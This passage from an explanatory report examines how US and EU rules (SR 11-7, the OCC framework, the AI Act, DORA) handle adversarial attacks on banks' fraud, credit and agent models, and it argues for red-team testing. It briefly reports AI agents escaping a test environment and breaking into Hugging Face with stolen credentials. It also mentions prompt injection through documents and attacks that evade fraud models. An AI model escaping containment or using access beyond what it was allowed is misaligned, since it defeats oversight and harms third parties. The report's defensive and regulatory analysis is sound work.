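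A person can still approve the wrong payment if the agent explains it using false data. Choi and colleagues saw this with programming assistants, which asked for permission before a harmful step but called it safe because they had misread the evidence. A payment screen could avoid part of this problem by taking the payee's name and the amount directly from the payment order and showing whether the user has paid that account before.

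## What financial regulators require

Most financial rules on AI concern how well a model works in ordinary use. A few also cover deliberate attempts to make a model fail, but those rules either exclude the models thieves have most reason to attack or let each firm choose its own test.

### US guidance from 2011 to 2026

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the losses that can follow when a bank relies on a wrong or misused model. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

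SR 11-7 asked banks to examine a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. It also told them to try extreme input values to find out where a model stops working, which was the closest it came to asking about adversarially chosen inputs. Such a test might reveal that a loan model breaks down when an applicant claims an income of $10 million. It would probably miss the FraudBench attacks, because they made small changes that produced applications with unremarkable values.

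The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the main checks and suggests testing a model on records and periods that its developers didn't use to build it. It no longer mentions extreme inputs, and it doesn't mention attackers.

"Outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with real outcomes, is the check most likely to reveal an attack. A bank that counted missed frauds would notice the thief in the invented payment service, but perhaps only after the thief had finished stealing. Outcomes analysis does not estimate beforehand how hard such an attack would be.

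The guidance also recommends more scrutiny for models that matter more to the bank, judged partly by the size of the portfolio they affect. For a minor model, listing it and monitoring its performance may be enough. But an attacker looks for the model that yields the most money for the least effort, which could be one the bank considers minor.

The guidance is not binding. A bank that doesn't follow it will face no supervisory criticism for that alone, though the agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

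### Why the agencies left agents out

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a random forest that scores card payments but not an LLM agent that sends payments. Banks should still use their general risk management to decide what controls an agent needs. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

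Commentators disagree about what the exclusion means. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* interprets it as recognition that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework. On this reading, the 2011 guidance addressed the danger of using bad models, and the new guidance also recognises the danger of not using models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* stresses that bankers now have to work out many of the problems for themselves.

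The speed of change is a good reason not to prescribe a detailed test for agents, but a weaker reason to set no expectation at all. Regulators could advise that someone independent try to misdirect an agent before it can move money, and that advice would still apply when the next model appeared.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework that its examiners may use when they review a bank's AI. The framework follows a recent executive order in using "super intelligence" for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC considers the framework most applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers the rest.

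Examiners can rate a system by how serious a failure would be, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how sophisticated it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Bankrbot, which could make large, irreversible payments in response to a public reply, would rate badly by these criteria.

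Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, also describes how a bank's monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. According to the summary, a bank may also treat the range of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its "attack surface", the places where an attacker could get in.

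Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks, which don't have to use it even to assess themselves. An examiner can ask how a bank's AI agent handles a malicious invoice, but the framework sets no standard for the bank's answer.

State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can do a lot without new rules because they already have tools for checking that these systems operate safely.

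Those tools are of limited use if examiners can't press their findings. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize a bank and escalate that criticism. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

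### The attorneys general's letter

In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their demand with the banking agencies' decision to exclude AI agents from their guidance.

The attorneys general base their argument on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged similar incidents. The attorneys general blame reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal and can teach it to do so recklessly. They think AI companies may be able to prevent such harm but lack the incentive to do it quickly. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily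 Intel, 2026) quotes their warning that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security".

The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) asks that experts oversee safety testing for the federal government, using consistent benchmarks. It also asks for government-led investigations of incidents, with public findings, and a guarantee that federal law won't override state AI laws.

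The incidents are good evidence that capable agents can do damage their developers didn't intend, but they don't show how attacks on banks' models would work, since nobody outside OpenAI tricked its agents into breaking into Hugging Face. Some of the proposals would help with both unintended damage and deliberate attacks. Public investigations would have been useful after the theft from Grok's wallet, where accounts still differ on how the wallet got its permissions. Consistent benchmarks would help less against attacks, because an attacker can look for weaknesses they don't cover.

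In June 2026, a month after Robinhood announced accounts for customers' own AI agents, House Democrats also asked the SEC about agents that trade. The market access rule already requires brokers to limit the orders such an agent can send, but it doesn't address what the agent read before it decided to trade.

### Credit scoring and fraud detection under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists as high-risk the systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, but exempts those that detect financial fraud, because the Act classifies systems mainly by the harm they could do to people's safety and rights. If a model wrongly rates someone a bad risk, that person may be unable to get a loan, a home or a phone contract, but when a fraud model approves a stolen card, the loss usually falls on a business.

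This makes sense for protecting borrowers, but it doesn't match attackers' incentives. The table combines the Act's categories with the scope of the US guidance.

| System at a bank | US model-risk guidance (not binding) | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model that scores people's credit | Covered | Covered |
| Model that detects payment fraud | Covered | Exempt |
| Trading model trained on market data | Covered | Not listed |
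| LLM agent that trades or pays | Excluded | Not listed |

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Of the rules on banks' models discussed here, Article 15 comes closest to legally requiring worst-case reliability.

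The duty is still vague. Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't specify how strong an attacker the system must withstand. Under Article 9, providers test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they define in advance, so a lender could pass by measuring average performance on ordinary applications. Providers of credit-scoring systems also assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

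It is also unclear whether every dishonest borrower counts as an unauthorised third party. An applicant who overstates their income to get past the model is lying, but otherwise uses the application form as the lender intended. The phrase about inputs designed to cause a mistake seems to cover this applicant, but the phrase about unauthorised parties fits a hacker better.

European standards bodies are writing technical standards that could make the duty more precise, and a lender that follows the official ones will be legally presumed to comply. EU legislators have agreed to postpone the credit-scoring duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and delays to the standards were a main reason. The rules will not cover a model already in use on that date unless its design later changes significantly.

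Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has explicitly required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially for "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety. A broker that builds a trading agent on one of these models benefits somewhat from this testing. But the tests won't necessarily show whether the agent would sell a customer's shares after reading a false report of an executive's arrest, because that depends partly on the broker's own instructions and news feed.

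### Attack tests under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It requires all but the smallest firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. The tests range from scanning for known software flaws to penetration testing, in which testers try to break in.

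Firms that regulators select, mostly large ones, must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. It works roughly as follows:

1. The firm chooses which critical functions to test, and its regulator approves the choice.
2. Specialists study which criminals or hostile states might attack the firm, and what methods they use.
3. A "red team" imitates those methods against the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The employees who defend the systems don't know that it is a test.
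4. Afterwards, attackers and defenders go through the attack together, and the firm draws up a plan to fix what they found.

A firm that uses its own employees as the red team must bring in outside testers for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outside testers.

Unlike the tests in the US guidance, the DORA test involves an opponent who can change tactics when something fails. But DORA is about the security of information systems, and it doesn't require the red team to look for payments that a fraud model wrongly approves. A team could succeed without testing the model, for example by stealing an administrator's password and sending itself money.

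DORA also seems to allow a test of the fraud model, since the model is part of a live payment system. Regulators approve the scope of testing, so they could probably encourage a bank to include the model under existing law. The red team might try to get $50,000 of payments approved using only what a card thief would have, without access to the bank's network.

### The warnings of 2026

Most of the several warnings that European authorities issued about AI and banks in 2026 concern a different problem from the one in the FraudBench experiments. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) quotes two of them, both from 7 July. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, expects the most capable AI models to strengthen cyber defences eventually. In the short to medium term, it thinks they favour attackers,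 who can find and exploit software flaws faster and on a larger scale. The Bank of England made a similar argument in its half-yearly financial stability report.

In September, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published a paper on the same danger. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026) describes models that can find critical flaws, write programs to exploit them and carry out multi-step attacks, so that an attacker needs less skill, time and money. These abilities can also help banks find flaws first and respond to attacks sooner. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made the same point about Anthropic's Mythos model and asked whether the current supervisory framework is appropriate, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption*.

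These warnings are about AI used to attack banks' software. For example, a hacker might use an AI model to find a bug in a payment server, then exploit it to send money abroad. The bank can repair the bug, and its fraud model may have had no part in the theft. The thief in the invented payment service instead sends payments through the proper channel, and every program runs as its developers intended. The fraud model gives the wrong answer, but there is no bug for the bank to repair.

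The two problems can overlap. A hacker who got into the bank's network could steal a copy of its fraud model, then practise evading it without risking any cards. Capable AI might also help thieves build substitute models.

Attacks on the models themselves get less attention in these warnings, but supervisors haven't ignored them. In a submission, the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns of prompt injection through documents that a financial firm's AI reads, and recommends red teaming to find such weaknesses. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that by October 2026, US and European banking regulators were examining AI agents as well as cyber defences.

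### Fixed tests or general principles

Regulators who want evidence about adversarially chosen inputs must decide how much of the test to prescribe. If they set only general principles, each firm chooses its own evidence and may pick an easy test. The FraudBench loan model looked safe under one test and failed badly under another. Two lenders using that model could both truthfully report having tested it against adversarial inputs, but only one would know it had a problem. A prescribed test would prevent this and let examiners compare lenders.

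But a regulator could also prescribe the wrong test. If a law had fixed the method before researchers learned to build the rules for loans into their attacks, lenders might have had to run the weaker test for years. Firms would also train their models to pass the required test, and Niewzwaag and colleagues found with credit models that such training may not protect against a different kind of attack.

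Strict requirements can make systems less useful. If every payment agent had to follow policies as strict as CaMeL's, the agents would fail to pay many genuine bills, and customers might move to services with weaker safeguards. Banks' lobbyists have generally asked for a lighter approach. The CBA (2025), a trade group for consumer banks, asked the US government to clarify how existing guidance applies to AI and opposed a "comprehensive regulatory overhaul".

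DORA suggests a compromise. It requires firms to have competent testers try to beat their defences at regular intervals and for a minimum time, but it lets the testers choose their methods and adopt better ones as researchers discover them. A similar rule for fraud and credit models could require a bank to write down its threat model, let an independent team attack within it, and report the successful attack that took the fewest resources, along with the fraud or credit model's false-positive rate.

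Small lenders may not be able to afford the skilled team such a rule would require. Many of them buy their models from the same few vendors, so it might be better to test each vendor's model once and share the results. DORA's three-year interval between tests is also too long for models that change often. A bank that retrains its fraud model every month would use 36 versions between tests. It could easily replay the old attacks against each new version, but a model that withstands those may still fail against new ones, as KataGo did after its developers trained it against known attacks.
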